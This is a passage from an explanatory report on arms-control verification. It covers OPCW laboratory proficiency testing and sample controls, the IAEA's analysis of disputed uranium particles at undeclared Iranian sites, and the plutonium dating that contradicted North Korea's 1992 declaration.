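Two laboratories can earn an A in each test without analysing the samples as participants, one by helping to prepare the samples and the other by helping to evaluate the reports. In the 58th test, these laboratories were in South Korea and Spain. The work requires expertise but does not test whether a laboratory can identify an unknown chemical within 15 days, so an A earned this way is weaker evidence of that skill.

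A designated laboratory that does badly in a test may be suspended or lose its designation. In either case, the Director-General stops sending it real samples. Any laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can enter another test.

Recovery takes time because a bad grade stays in the record until newer tests replace it. The laboratory of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force got two Cs and then a B in its last three tests. It needs two consecutive As to bring its record to B, A, A. The OPCW has recently held two tests a year, so that would take about a year.

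### Blood and urine

Since 2016, the OPCW has designated laboratories separately for biomedical samples, mainly blood and urine. A laboratory may hold either designation or both. Biomedical samples can show whether a person was exposed, which soil cannot, but the traces are much fainter and the chemicals may have changed in the body.

A designated laboratory normally has to enter the annual biomedical test. It needs two As, or an A and a B, in its last two tests. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024), two consecutive Bs or a single C or D lead to temporary suspension. A laboratory that reports a false positive loses its designation. In August 2024 there were 18 biomedical laboratories, one of them suspended, in 14 countries.

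For the tenth biomedical test, the OPCW (2025) used two Novichok-type nerve agents, A-230 and A-232, and the acid each breaks down into. Of the 24 regular participants, 22 identified all four chemicals with sufficient data, including laboratories in Iran, China and Russia. A Moroccan police laboratory found none of them, reported two chemicals that were not there and received an F. Within months, it took the 58th environmental test as an ungraded trial participant and documented all seven chemicals. A single result can therefore misrepresent a laboratory's ability, which is a reason to require several good tests in a row.

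### Where the laboratories are

In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries:

| Region | Laboratories | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe, including Russia | 14 | Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Russia (2), Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom |
| Asia, including Türkiye | 11 | China (2), India (2), Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea (2), Türkiye |
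| Americas | 3 | Brazil, the United States (2) |
| Oceania | 1 | Australia |
| Africa | 0 | None |

Four of the 29 designated laboratories were under suspension. Exactly four have grades that fall short of the rule, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, so these are presumably the suspended ones. The Director-General can choose from 300 pairs among the other 25.

Iran has no laboratory in the IAEA's network, but its defence laboratory holds both OPCW designations. Russia has two laboratories on each list. A government that trusts its own chemists' proficiency test results will find it awkward to call the tests worthless. It can still complain that the OPCW chose its rivals' laboratories for a particular case. That complaint is hard to check publicly because the identities of the laboratories that did the analysis are secret.

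The gap in Africa may matter if an African state disputes a result and wants a laboratory in its own region. Laboratories from South Africa, Nigeria, Morocco, Kenya and Tanzania took part in the 58th test, and the South African and Nigerian ones each earned a B. The OPCW also runs a programme that pairs laboratories and exchanges their staff for training.

### From the OPCW Laboratory to the designated laboratories

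Samples leaving an inspected country go first to the OPCW Laboratory, which was in Rijswijk during the 2003 exercise and is now at the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology in nearby Pijnacker-Nootdorp. Staff check the seals and weights, replace the original labels with codes, and prepare two further items to send with each sample.

The designated laboratories receive two control samples along with the inspection samples. One is a matrix blank, made of material similar to the samples but without the chemicals of interest, and the other is a positive control, which contains a known added chemical. The laboratories also take a method blank of their own through the same preparation as the samples to reveal contamination from their solvents and glassware.

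The blank's matrix has to match the sample's because ordinary substances can interfere with the analysis. Soil from a bomb crater may contain fuel, explosive residue and burnt plastic. A blank of clean garden soil would not show whether chemists could mistake something in the burnt plastic for a nerve agent.

Each of at least two designated laboratories then receives an equivalent set of sample, blank and control, without being told which is which. The OPCW holds the key and can compare the three results:

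| Real sample | Blank | Positive control | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nerve agent | Nothing | The added chemical | The finding passes both checks |
| Nerve agent | The same agent | The added chemical | Contamination or a mix-up, so the finding is in doubt |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The method failed, so the negative result means little |
| The control's chemical | Nothing | Nerve agent | Someone has probably swapped the two items |

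The check in the last row works only if the control contains a different chemical from the one in the real sample. If both contained sarin, a swap would go unnoticed. But a different chemical can help the laboratory guess which item is real, because the news may already have reported an attack with sarin. The OPCW has to decide in each case which risk matters more. Control samples can also cause political trouble, as one did after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018.

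If the real sample appears clean, the control is most useful when the amount added to it is close to the lowest level that the inspectors care about.

Like the IAEA's blind controls, these items test a laboratory's everyday work, which announced proficiency tests cannot do. They also show how well the method worked in the particular case.

### What counts as an identification

An accused state will first ask how the chemists know which molecule they found. According to Bekiroğlu Ataş, a designated laboratory combines several spectrometric methods, because each gives different information about the same molecule:

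- Gas chromatography with electron ionisation gives a pattern of fragments to compare with reference data, as in the on-site analysis.
- Chemical ionisation is gentler. More of the molecules stay whole, so chemists can find their total mass.
- High-resolution mass spectrometry measures mass precisely enough to narrow down the chemical formula.
- Liquid chromatography with two stages of mass spectrometry suits compounds that don't vaporise easily, including many breakdown products of nerve agents.

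Sarin has a molecular mass of 140.040 atomic mass units, and nonenal, a compound that gives stale beer its taste, has a mass of 140.120. An instrument that measures to the nearest whole unit records both as 140, but a high-resolution instrument separates them easily.

Precision alone would not distinguish the two V-type nerve agents mentioned earlier, because they contain the same atoms. Chemists would need to compare the retention index with that of a reference sample. If no reference exists, they may have to synthesise the suspected chemical and run it on the same instrument.

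The OPCW grades participants under a work instruction on evaluation that it revised in April 2025. Its main practical demand, as the 58th test showed, is sufficient supporting data for every chemical, since a correct name alone scores nothing. In that test, participants most often failed to document N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine, and nine of the 25 lost the point for it.

### When the laboratories disagree

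Requiring two laboratories to agree makes a false accusation less likely but a weak trace harder to confirm. If each laboratory independently has a 90% chance of finding a faint trace that is in the sample, both will find it 81% of the time and both will miss it 1% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, only one will find it and their reports will conflict.

The OPCW's published designation rules contain no procedure for resolving a conflict in which one laboratory reports an agent and another reports nothing. The obvious first step is to check the control samples. The negative result is weak evidence if that laboratory also missed the agent in the positive control, and the positive result is doubtful if the other laboratory also found the agent in the blank.

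When both sets of controls are sound, the results may differ because one portion of soil held more of the agent or because one laboratory concentrated its extract more. In the 2003 exercise, only one of the three laboratories found a second scheduled chemical, after heavy concentration, so the other two had not necessarily made a mistake.

A third laboratory could analyse one of the reserve portions, but going by the majority would be a poor way to settle the matter, because two laboratories with insensitive methods could miss a chemical that the other had correctly detected. The OPCW would do better to ask the third laboratory to test specifically for the disputed chemical at the reported level, alongside a control containing that amount. If doubt remained, the OPCW could treat the chemical as unconfirmed in the inspection report and still rely on any others that the first two laboratories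 had both found.

### How much a second laboratory adds

Suppose that each of two laboratories wrongly reports a nerve agent in 1% of clean samples. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about the same sample is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 cases. They would also have to name the same wrong chemical. If their errors were spread evenly over 20 chemicals, matching errors would occur only once in 200,000 cases.

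The 1% false-positive rate is an assumption, and the proficiency tests cannot confirm it for a single laboratory. A laboratory with that rate, taking one test a year, would report a false positive about once every 100 years.

Such errors do happen among test participants as a whole. The OPCW (2000) could not score three of 24 laboratories in the sixth test because they had reported false positives or irrelevant chemicals. Participants reported one false positive chemical in the 48th test (OPCW, 2021) and seven in the 51st, two of them from the same Moroccan laboratory (OPCW, 2022). No participant received an F in the 58th test. Many participants are not designated, so the rate among designated laboratories is probably lower.

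The assumption that the laboratories err independently is more doubtful. Designated laboratories exchange methods, and many use the same OPCW database. This improves their work, but a wrong database entry could lead two of them to make the same error. If a tenth of each laboratory's false positives came from a shared cause, that cause would make both err together in about 0.1% of clean samples. Adding the much rarer coincidences gives a combined rate of about one in 925, more than ten times the rate from the simple calculation. The Director-General can reduce this risk by choosing laboratories with different equipment and methods.

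A second laboratory is no help against the dirty scoop described earlier, because both laboratories correctly find the contaminant. Suppose that dirty scoops contaminate one clean sample in 500, and that every laboratory detects the contamination. With a 1% rate of independent laboratory error, the chance of a false finding becomes:

| Laboratories that must agree | False findings from laboratory error alone | False findings including the dirty scoop |
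| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 83 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 476 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |

Analysis by a second laboratory removes most of the error. A third laboratory adds almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the scoop used to collect the sample. Detecting that error takes a field blank or a duplicate sample from the site, since the blank prepared in the Netherlands was never there.

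### Laboratories for biological toxins

Neither designation scheme has a dedicated test for large biological toxins such as ricin, a protein from castor beans that is on the Convention's strictest control list. A ricin molecule is more than 400 times as heavy as a sarin molecule and cannot pass through a gas chromatograph intact. Chemists may use antibodies that bind to it, cut it into smaller pieces for mass spectrometry, or test whether it still damages the cell machinery that makes proteins.

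A laboratory with perfect grades for nerve agents may therefore be poor at finding ricin. If the OPCW sent a suspected ricin sample to laboratories abroad, an accused state could point out that they had never qualified for this kind of work.

The OPCW ran seven exercises and a first trial proficiency test between 2016 and 2024, then a second trial, on ricin, from August 2025 to March 2026. In the second trial, it gave 21 As, three Bs and two Ds, and no laboratory reported a false positive (OPCW, 2026). The result is encouraging, but the grades may overstate the overall ability of the 31 laboratories that entered, because three withdrew after receiving their samples and two switched to ungraded participation. The trial did not affect designation.

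In October 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council considered a draft decision to set up a network of laboratories for biotoxin analysis. Britain supported it because the network would help the OPCW identify a toxin quickly and attribute its use, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The laboratories could help identify a toxin quickly, but attributing its use would require other evidence too. That month the Secretariat also began inviting African member states to apply for a 2027 research fellowship in biotoxin analysis, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*.

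The Council backed the decision unanimously, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which Britain delivered in November. The statement does not mention a vote by the Conference itself, and biotoxins do not appear in the agenda for 23 to 27 November described in TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It is therefore unclear whether the Conference also had to adopt the decision, or did so.

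## Iran's contamination and planting explanations for uranium particles

Since 2003, Iran has given the IAEA several explanations for uranium particles found on its territory: contaminated imported parts, a fluctuation in an enrichment plant, scrap metal, old mining work and sabotage. Iran has mostly accepted that the particles were on the inspectors' cloths. The two sides disagree about how the particles reached the sites, which a custody record that starts at collection cannot show.

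### Enriched uranium at known plants

In 2003 the IAEA found traces of highly enriched uranium at the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and at Kalaye Electric, a workshop where Iran had tested and assembled centrifuges. Iran said the uranium had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad. The centrifuges followed a Pakistani design, and Pakistan had enriched uranium for its own weapons, so a used part could well have carried uranium dust from Pakistan.

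Inspectors could test this explanation. If Iran was right, the particles should have clustered on the imported parts and been rare on parts made in Iran, and their isotopic composition should have matched that of dust from the supplier's plant. Inspectors needed the supplier's help to check the isotopes. Undeclared enrichment in Iran would probably have left particles on floors and pipework too, including some from the intermediate stages of enrichment.

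The IAEA's Board had encouraged Iran not to put nuclear material into the Natanz pilot plant while related questions were open (IAEA, 2003). New uranium would also have mixed with the old dust and made it harder to trace. A year after the discovery, the source of the traces was still the agency's major concern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran’s Nuclear Disclosure*.

Another finding took only a few months to settle. In January 2023, swipes at the Fordow enrichment plant picked up particles enriched to almost 84%, although Iran had declared production only up to 60%. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations while it was changing how the plant ran, and by the end of May the IAEA had no further questions. Fordow was a declared plant that inspectors visited regularly, and they could compare Iran's explanation with the plant's operating records, which an undeclared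 site would not have.

### Three undeclared sites

In 2019 and 2020, inspectors took swipe samples at three places that Iran had never declared. In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a full assessment of what the inspectors had found, and Grossi delivered it on 31 May 2025 (GOV/2025/25).

| Site | Sampled | Uranium particles | Iran's explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turquzabad, a storage yard in Tehran | 22 February 2019 | Processed natural uranium, and low-enriched uranium, some of it up to 18% | Scrap from declared plants, then sabotage |
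| Marivan, near Abadeh | 27 August 2020 | Depleted uranium | Mining by another country in the 1960s and 1970s |
| Varamin | 28 September 2020 | Processed natural uranium | Sabotage, and a sodium sulphate works |

"Natural" here describes the mix of isotopes. Someone had processed the uranium chemically but not enriched it. Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment has removed some of the uranium-235.

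Public allegations about a yard at Turquzabad appeared in September 2018. The IAEA could not confirm them at first and began watching the yard in commercial satellite images. From early November the images showed someone scraping and landscaping the ground. In January 2019 Iran told the agency that the yard had never held undeclared material. Inspectors took swipe samples there the following month.

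Iran's first explanation was that the yard at Turquzabad dealt in scrap metal and might have received equipment from declared plants. In particular, the uranium plant at Bandar Abbas had sold a machine once used at the Isfahan conversion facility, which prepares uranium for enrichment. The IAEA checked these places. Particles from Bandar Abbas typically contain certain impurities. The uranium-rich particles from Turquzabad lacked them, so the agency found the explanation not credible.

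The IAEA believes that Iran ran an undeclared pilot plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003, which turned uranium ore into oxide and possibly, on a laboratory scale, into the compounds used for enrichment. Iran first raised the possibility of sabotage by a third party, and later said that the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt. The agency's samples and satellite images did not support the salt explanation. Iran replied that work had ended in 2004 for economic reasons and that not finding the salt does not show that it was never made there. This reply is reasonable, since sodium sulphate dissolves easily and the site had been unused for 16 years. But salt production would not explain processed uranium at the site, so Iran also needs the sabotage explanation.

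Marivan had an explosives test area and a support area. The IAEA believes that Iran carried out four tests there in 2003 with full-size hemispherical implosion systems, which squeeze the core of a nuclear weapon. Iran attributed the depleted uranium in the support area to a mine that another country had operated decades earlier. Ores do not contain depleted uranium, so under Iran's explanation it would presumably have arrived in equipment such as radiation shielding.

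In May 2023 Grossi reported that the question of these particles was "no longer outstanding at this stage". The 2025 assessment stated that this does not mean resolved, and noted that Iran could also have used depleted uranium in a neutron source, a device that starts a chain reaction. But the IAEA left Marivan off its list of sites where Iran had given no credible account of the nuclear material. It still rejects Iran's account of what happened there, including the claim that a small bunker had sheltered bomb disposal staff. The agency pointed out that staff on an outdoor range can stand further away.

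### The match with a declared laboratory

The strongest evidence against the scrap and sabotage explanations for Turquzabad comes from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran. Between 1995 and 2000, scientists there made uranium metal in experiments that Iran declared only in 2003. Almost all of the uranium came from a single foreign supplier and contained an unusual proportion of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors and is practically absent from natural ore. The export documents recorded this proportion, and IAEA measurements confirmed it. The proportions of uranium-236 and uranium-234 together can be used to identify the material.

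In 2022 Iran dissolved what it declared as 302.7 kilograms of uranium metal and waste from these experiments at Isfahan, with the IAEA monitoring. The share of uranium-236 in the tank was lower than it should have been, which meant that other uranium without the signature was in there too. The agency could calculate how much:

uranium from the laboratory = total uranium in the tank × (measured share of uranium-236 / share in the laboratory's uranium)

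For example, using invented figures, if the tank held 300 kilograms and its uranium-236 share was 10% too low, only 270 kilograms would have come from the laboratory, leaving 32.7 kilograms of the declared amount unaccounted for. The IAEA found that the real shortfall was well outside the measurement error.

Iran replies that the material was under IAEA seal from 2003 until it was dissolved, so nothing can be missing. But the seal shows only that nobody removed anything after 2003. Inspectors could not accurately measure the uranium in the waste at the time, so they relied on Iran's figure. The IAEA traces the shortfall to that declaration. Iran can fairly point out that the agency used better instruments in 2014 and concluded that any difference was within measurement error. In February 2024 Iran corrected its accounts for the Isfahan plant, then withdrew the corrections in October.

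The agency found particles with the same signature in samples from the Isfahan dissolution and from Turquzabad. It concluded that the yard had held the laboratory's uranium, equipment contaminated with it, or both. Iran says the agency never told it about the match. The assessment concedes that Iran had learned of the match only recently and might need more time to respond.

The laboratory's uranium also connects the yard with Lavisan-Shian, a fourth site, where the IAEA believes Iran used about ten kilograms of this undeclared metal to develop neutron sources. Iran had demolished the buildings there by the time inspectors arrived in June 2004. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) wrote in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the clearance had left nothing worth sampling and that Iran had refused access to the rubble. In 2019, the IAEA still saw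 no value in sampling there.

### Iran's case for sabotage

Iran answered the assessment in a note that the IAEA circulated in June 2025 as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (INFCIRC/1297). Iran wrote that its security authorities had found new clues that sabotage or some other malicious act had contaminated the sites. Iranian officials had presented the clues to the agency in Tehran on 28 May. The officials alleged that a secret network of Iranians, some with dual nationality, had worked with citizens of at least three named countries to discredit Iran by spreading uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin.

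According to the IAEA's assessment, Iran's evidence consisted of official documents in Persian, information from Western media and printouts of two emails. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster, reported that ISNA, an Iranian news agency, had described the evidence as including physical traces of tampering, but the IAEA's list contains no physical evidence. The agency decided that Iran's unsupported claims could not change its assessment. Iran promised further documents.

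Three arguments in the note deserve separate consideration.

During the 2019 visit, inspectors noticed an unusual number of security cameras on one of the warehouses at Turquzabad. In March 2022 they asked whether the cameras had recorded any sabotage. Iran answered that it had installed them only after 27 September 2018, when the site became public, so they could not have captured anything earlier. The IAEA replied that open sources, including photographs in Iranian media, showed the cameras in place before that date. Iran denied that such photographs existed and complained that the agency had not shown them to it. The agency could settle this point by publishing the dated photographs, and it has an obvious interest in doing so.

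Even if Iran is right, its answer limits when a saboteur could have acted. Anyone spreading uranium at Turquzabad between late September 2018 and the inspectors' visit would have been in front of the cameras. A saboteur would therefore have had to act before the cameras went up, and enough uranium dust would have had to survive the groundwork that began in November. Uranium dust is persistent enough to survive such work, but the saboteur could not have known that it would be.

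The IAEA acknowledges that it does not know where the low-enriched particles came from, including those enriched to 18%. Iran replied that it did not know either, and that sabotage was the plausible cause. This is a gap in the agency's account, because making uranium metal and processing ore do not enrich uranium. The agency assessed that the yard may also have held equipment from other sites, which could explain the particles but does not identify their source. The lack of an explanation is not evidence of sabotage in particular.

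Iran argued that the IAEA's whole assessment rested on fabricated documents from Israel, which it accuses of sabotaging its nuclear programme and murdering its scientists. The assessment acknowledges using third-party information but does not name the source. Some of the leads came from the Nuclear Archive, a collection of documents on Iran's past weapons programme. *The Amad Plan Pilot Uranium Conversion Site, Which Iran Denies Ever Existed* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) uses the archive to describe a plant southeast of Tehran, dismantled in 2004, that closely resembles the IAEA's account of Varamin. Iran's objection to the source of the information is its best argument, because a government that wanted to plant uranium could also supply the documents that sent inspectors to look for it.

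The IAEA independently located Marivan by matching the shapes of mountains in ground photographs with commercial satellite images, and inspectors compared the photographs with the landscape when they arrived. These checks show that the photographs depict the real place, but not that everything in them is authentic. Iran calls the photographs of neutron detectors highly questionable.

Iran also argued that the Board had closed the whole subject in December 2015, when it ended its consideration of Iran's past activities, including Parchin. But inspectors collected the samples from the three sites after that decision, so the Board could not have considered them.

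### What each explanation predicts

Planting is a hypothesis like the others, and it makes predictions that inspectors can check.

| Evidence | Undeclared work | Innocent transfer, such as scrap | Contamination by inspectors | Planting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swipes of the inspectors' clothing | Clean | Clean | Match the site | Clean |
| Results from different laboratories | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
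| Variety of particles | Fits the processes used | Fits the place the scrap came from, impurities included | Fits places the inspectors had recently visited | Depends on what the planter could get |
| Related sites | Match where equipment moved between them | Match the source | Match unrelated sites on the same trip | Match only if the planter reached both |
| Clearance before access | Likely | Only for ordinary reasons | Only for ordinary reasons | Only for ordinary reasons |

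The top two rows do not help distinguish undeclared work from planting, and the 2025 assessment does not include either set of results. In its note, however, Iran does not accuse the inspectors of bringing the uranium. The inspectors found depleted uranium at Marivan and processed natural uranium at Varamin a month later, whereas a contaminated team would more likely have left the same dust at both sites.

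The variety of particles makes planting harder to believe. At Turquzabad, a saboteur would have needed at least three materials: processed natural uranium, low-enriched uranium, and uranium with the laboratory's signature. The last is the hardest to reconcile with Iran's explanation. A saboteur could have obtained it from the foreign supplier's stock or taken it from the laboratory before the IAEA sealed it in 2003. A theft would have left a gap in the laboratory's accounts, and Iran insists that there is none. A saboteur could still have used the supplier's stock, but would have had to choose it years before the IAEA made the comparison that made it significant.

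The presence of natural uranium rather than weapon-grade uranium is weak evidence for or against planting. Someone trying to frame Iran might be expected to use weapon-grade uranium because it is far more alarming, but a clever planter would pick something believable.

The IAEA also links two of the sites. It believes that when Iran closed Varamin, 13 containers of equipment, including small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride (the gas used in enrichment), left the site and ended up at Turquzabad. It cites samples from both places in support. Iran replied that the agency was relying on a single poor-quality satellite image. That would be a good objection if the image were the only evidence, but the particles found at both sites also support the move. A saboteur could have produced the same pattern by planting particles in both places, which would have been easy at Varamin, a demolished site,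 but harder at Turquzabad, a working yard with people coming and going.

### Clearing the sites

Investigators usually treat cleaning a site before an inspection as a sign of guilt. How strongly it suggests guilt depends on when the cleaning happened and whether there was an ordinary reason for it.

| Site | Clearance the IAEA observed | Iran's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varamin | January to May 2004: most buildings demolished, ground scraped | One building was due for a new use |
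| Turquzabad | July 2018 to February 2019: containers dismantled, ground scraped | A tenant did minor work for the landlord before moving out |
| Marivan support area | July to December 2019: most main buildings demolished | Scavengers took the iron from an abandoned site |
| Marivan test area | December 2020 to January 2021: control bunker demolished | The bunker had belonged to a depot for defusing munitions |

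The 2004 clearance at Varamin is weak evidence for or against the planting of particles, because it took place 15 years before the IAEA asked about the site. An owner could have demolished the buildings whether they had been a secret uranium plant or a failed salt works.

The timing at Marivan is much harder to explain innocently. Demolition started immediately after the IAEA told Iran about the results from Turquzabad. The IAEA asked Iran to stop on 17 July 2019, but the demolition continued until December. Scavengers might have chosen that month by coincidence, but they would hardly have demolished the bunker as well, soon after inspectors visited in August 2020 and were unable to enter it. Iran claims that a senior IAEA official who visited the support area agreed that this kind of demolition was not a clean-up, but the agency listed it as one.

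Work on the containers at Turquzabad had begun by July 2018, two months before the site became public. As Iran says, dismantling containers is normal at a scrap yard, but the IAEA believes that some containers left intact in 2018 for an unknown location. At a meeting on 29 April 2025, Iran showed a video of how quickly workers could take such a container apart. It has also offered the agency a visit to the smelter that it says received the metal. The agency was willing to go but noted that the visit would not explain the particles or show what had been in the containers.

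The IAEA accused Iran of collecting and analysing the agency's highly confidential documents, which, according to Albright and colleagues, included questions that inspectors intended to ask. A state that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers, and if it also knew where inspectors would swipe, it could clean those surfaces. Iran called the accusation slander and demanded its withdrawal.

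### Why the particles alone cannot decide

The likelihood ratio, a standard tool for weighing evidence, makes it possible to state exactly what the particles prove. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival explanation is true:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if Iran stored undeclared uranium) / P(evidence if someone planted uranium)

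Suppose that swipes would pick up uranium 90% of the time at a yard that had stored it, and also 90% of the time at a yard where a saboteur had scattered it. After a positive result, an observer multiplies their earlier odds on the two explanations by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. An observer who thought the explanations equally likely before the result should still think so afterwards. More swipes do not help, because each positive one multiplies the odds by one again.

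The particles are still strong evidence against other explanations, such as a false positive from a clean yard. If storage would produce a positive result 90% of the time and a clean yard only 1% of the time, through error, a positive result is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 times as likely with storage as with a clean yard. Iran therefore had to explain the particles.

To separate storage from planting, an observer needs evidence that one of them makes much more probable. The figures below are invented, but they show how this would work at Turquzabad:

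| Evidence | Probability if Iran stored uranium | Probability if someone planted it | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium on the cloths | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Particles with the laboratory's signature | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| Someone scrapes the ground before the visit | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Particles of up to 18% that nobody can explain | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 1 × 10 × 3 × 0.5 = 15. An observer who started at even odds would put the probability of storage at 15 / 16, or about 94%. Someone who initially thought planting was 15 times as likely as storage, perhaps because of Israel's record of covert operations in Iran, would end up at even odds. Two governments could therefore agree on every measurement and disagree about whether storage or planting explains the particles.

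The result depends heavily on the signature. If saboteurs had easy access to uranium from the laboratory or its supplier, particles with the signature would be as likely after planting as after storage. That ratio would fall to one and the total to 1.5, leaving the probability of storage at 60%. Iran's most effective reply would therefore address who else possessed this uranium. In its note, Iran disputes whether anyone had told it about the match, which is a complaint about procedure, and doesn't offer another source for the uranium.

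Multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. If the saboteurs and the third party were the same government, the documents describing a site and the particles found there would not be independent, since a planter would make sure they agreed. Together they would then be hardly stronger than either alone. The most useful corroboration comes from sources that a planter did not control. At Turquzabad these include the commercial satellite images, the uranium that Iran itself dissolved at Isfahan, and photographs in the Iranian press, if the IAEA can produce them.

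Iran's changes of explanation add little to this evidence. A state hiding a programme would change its story each time inspectors disproved the last one, but so would an innocent state that was guessing where the uranium had come from. Some of Iran's explanations do count against it, because they included claims, for example about the impurities at Bandar Abbas, that failed when checked.

### What the Board decided

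On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's Board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at all three sites and had been seeking explanations since. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours a negotiated settlement, wrote in *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* that the IAEA's assessment made a "clear, compelling case" that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations.

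On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board adopted a resolution drafted by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, with 19 members in favour, 11 abstaining, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso against (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025). In the preamble, the Board deplored Iran's clearing of sites and its repeated failure to give technically credible explanations for the uranium particles (IAEA, 2025). The Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

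Neither finding required the Board to decide between storage and planting. The finding of non-compliance concerned Iran's cooperation, and the other concerned what the agency could verify. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the Board can find against a state while the origin of the particles remains uncertain. Iran could reply that this puts the burden of proof on the accused, and that secret sabotage is very hard to prove. But the agency had asked for technically credible answers, not proof beyond doubt, and several of Iran's answers failed when inspectors checked them.

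Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the vote, and the loss of access that followed drew attention away from the three sites. On 20 November 2025 the Board passed another resolution, this one demanding full compliance, by 19 votes to three, with 12 abstentions. China, Niger and Russia voted against it, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In June 2026 Grossi reported that Iran had not engaged with the agency on the unresolved issues during the previous quarter, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Iran dismissed that report as a "tool of political pressure", according to Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog* (2026).

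On 10 June 2026 the IAEA's Board cited its earlier finding of non-compliance and regretted that Iran had done nothing to remedy it in the 12 months since. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. The Board also said it was ready to take further action, including on the timing and content of a report to the Security Council.

Inspectors may never get new samples from the three sites, because Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and the agency has had no access under it since. Fresh swipes would also be less informative than the first ones, because Iran or its tenants have scraped the yard and demolished the buildings. A laboratory that Iran trusts could still test whether particles on the archived cloths from Turquzabad match the Jabr Ibn Hayan metal.

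The containers that the IAEA believes left Turquzabad intact would be even better evidence. Someone who scattered dust around a yard would have had little reason to contaminate the inside of closed containers, so heavy contamination there that matched the laboratory's signature would be very hard to attribute to sabotage. Clean containers would prove less, because Iran could have washed them at any time since 2018. Iran says that none of the containers survives.

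## Disputed nuclear samples in North Korea and Syria

Like Iran, North Korea in 1992 and Syria in 2008 mostly accepted the laboratories' results but disputed what the results meant. Inspectors never gained access to the sites that could have settled the dispute in North Korea. In Syria, they gained full access only after the fall of the government that had refused it.

### North Korea's declaration

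North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. That May, it told the IAEA that it had run only one campaign to separate plutonium, in spring 1990, and had obtained about 100 grams. In a campaign, a plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. Officials said the fuel was a few damaged rods from the small reactor at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. A hundred grams is too little for even a crude bomb, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994).

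Inspectors took samples of the separated plutonium and the waste, and swiped the inside of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. The plant's staff were willing to sample the most radioactive waste but had no proper way to reach it, and some received excessive radiation doses while improvising. The IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf and other laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples.

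### How americium dates plutonium

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays to americium-241 every 14.3 years. Americium is a different element, so purifying the plutonium removes it. The americium then builds up again at a known rate. The glove boxes were a good place to take samples because workers handled freshly purified plutonium there.

Each atom of plutonium-241 that decays becomes one atom of americium-241. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the plutonium-241 that remains, the time since separation in years is

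t = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R).

A ratio of 0.10 gives 14.3 × 0.1375, or about two years. The formula ignores the decay of the americium itself, which has a half-life of more than 400 years. For a swipe taken in mid-1992, it predicts these ratios:

| Date of separation | Expected ratio in mid-1992 |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-1991 | 0.05 |
| Mid-1990 | 0.10 |
| Mid-1989 | 0.16 |

According to Albright, the IAEA's analyses suggested separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. A 5% error in measuring a ratio of 0.10 would shift a campaign's date by only about five weeks, so a competent laboratory could easily tell these years apart.

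A swipe that picks up plutonium of different ages can give a false date. Equal amounts from 1989 and 1991, for example, would have a ratio of about 0.10 and appear to date from 1990. But a mixture can never look younger than its youngest component, so the 1991 date is the hardest to reconcile with a single campaign in 1990. North Korea could have answered that its staff purified the 1990 plutonium again a year later, which would have made it look newer without any new fuel. The replies Albright recorded did not include this claim.

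### North Korea's reply

The IAEA found two other inconsistencies. Fuel that stays in a reactor longer produces plutonium with a larger share of plutonium-240, so waste and plutonium from the same rods should have the same share. The share in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium North Korea had presented, which implied that the plant had processed other rods too. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which implied that it had produced more plutonium.

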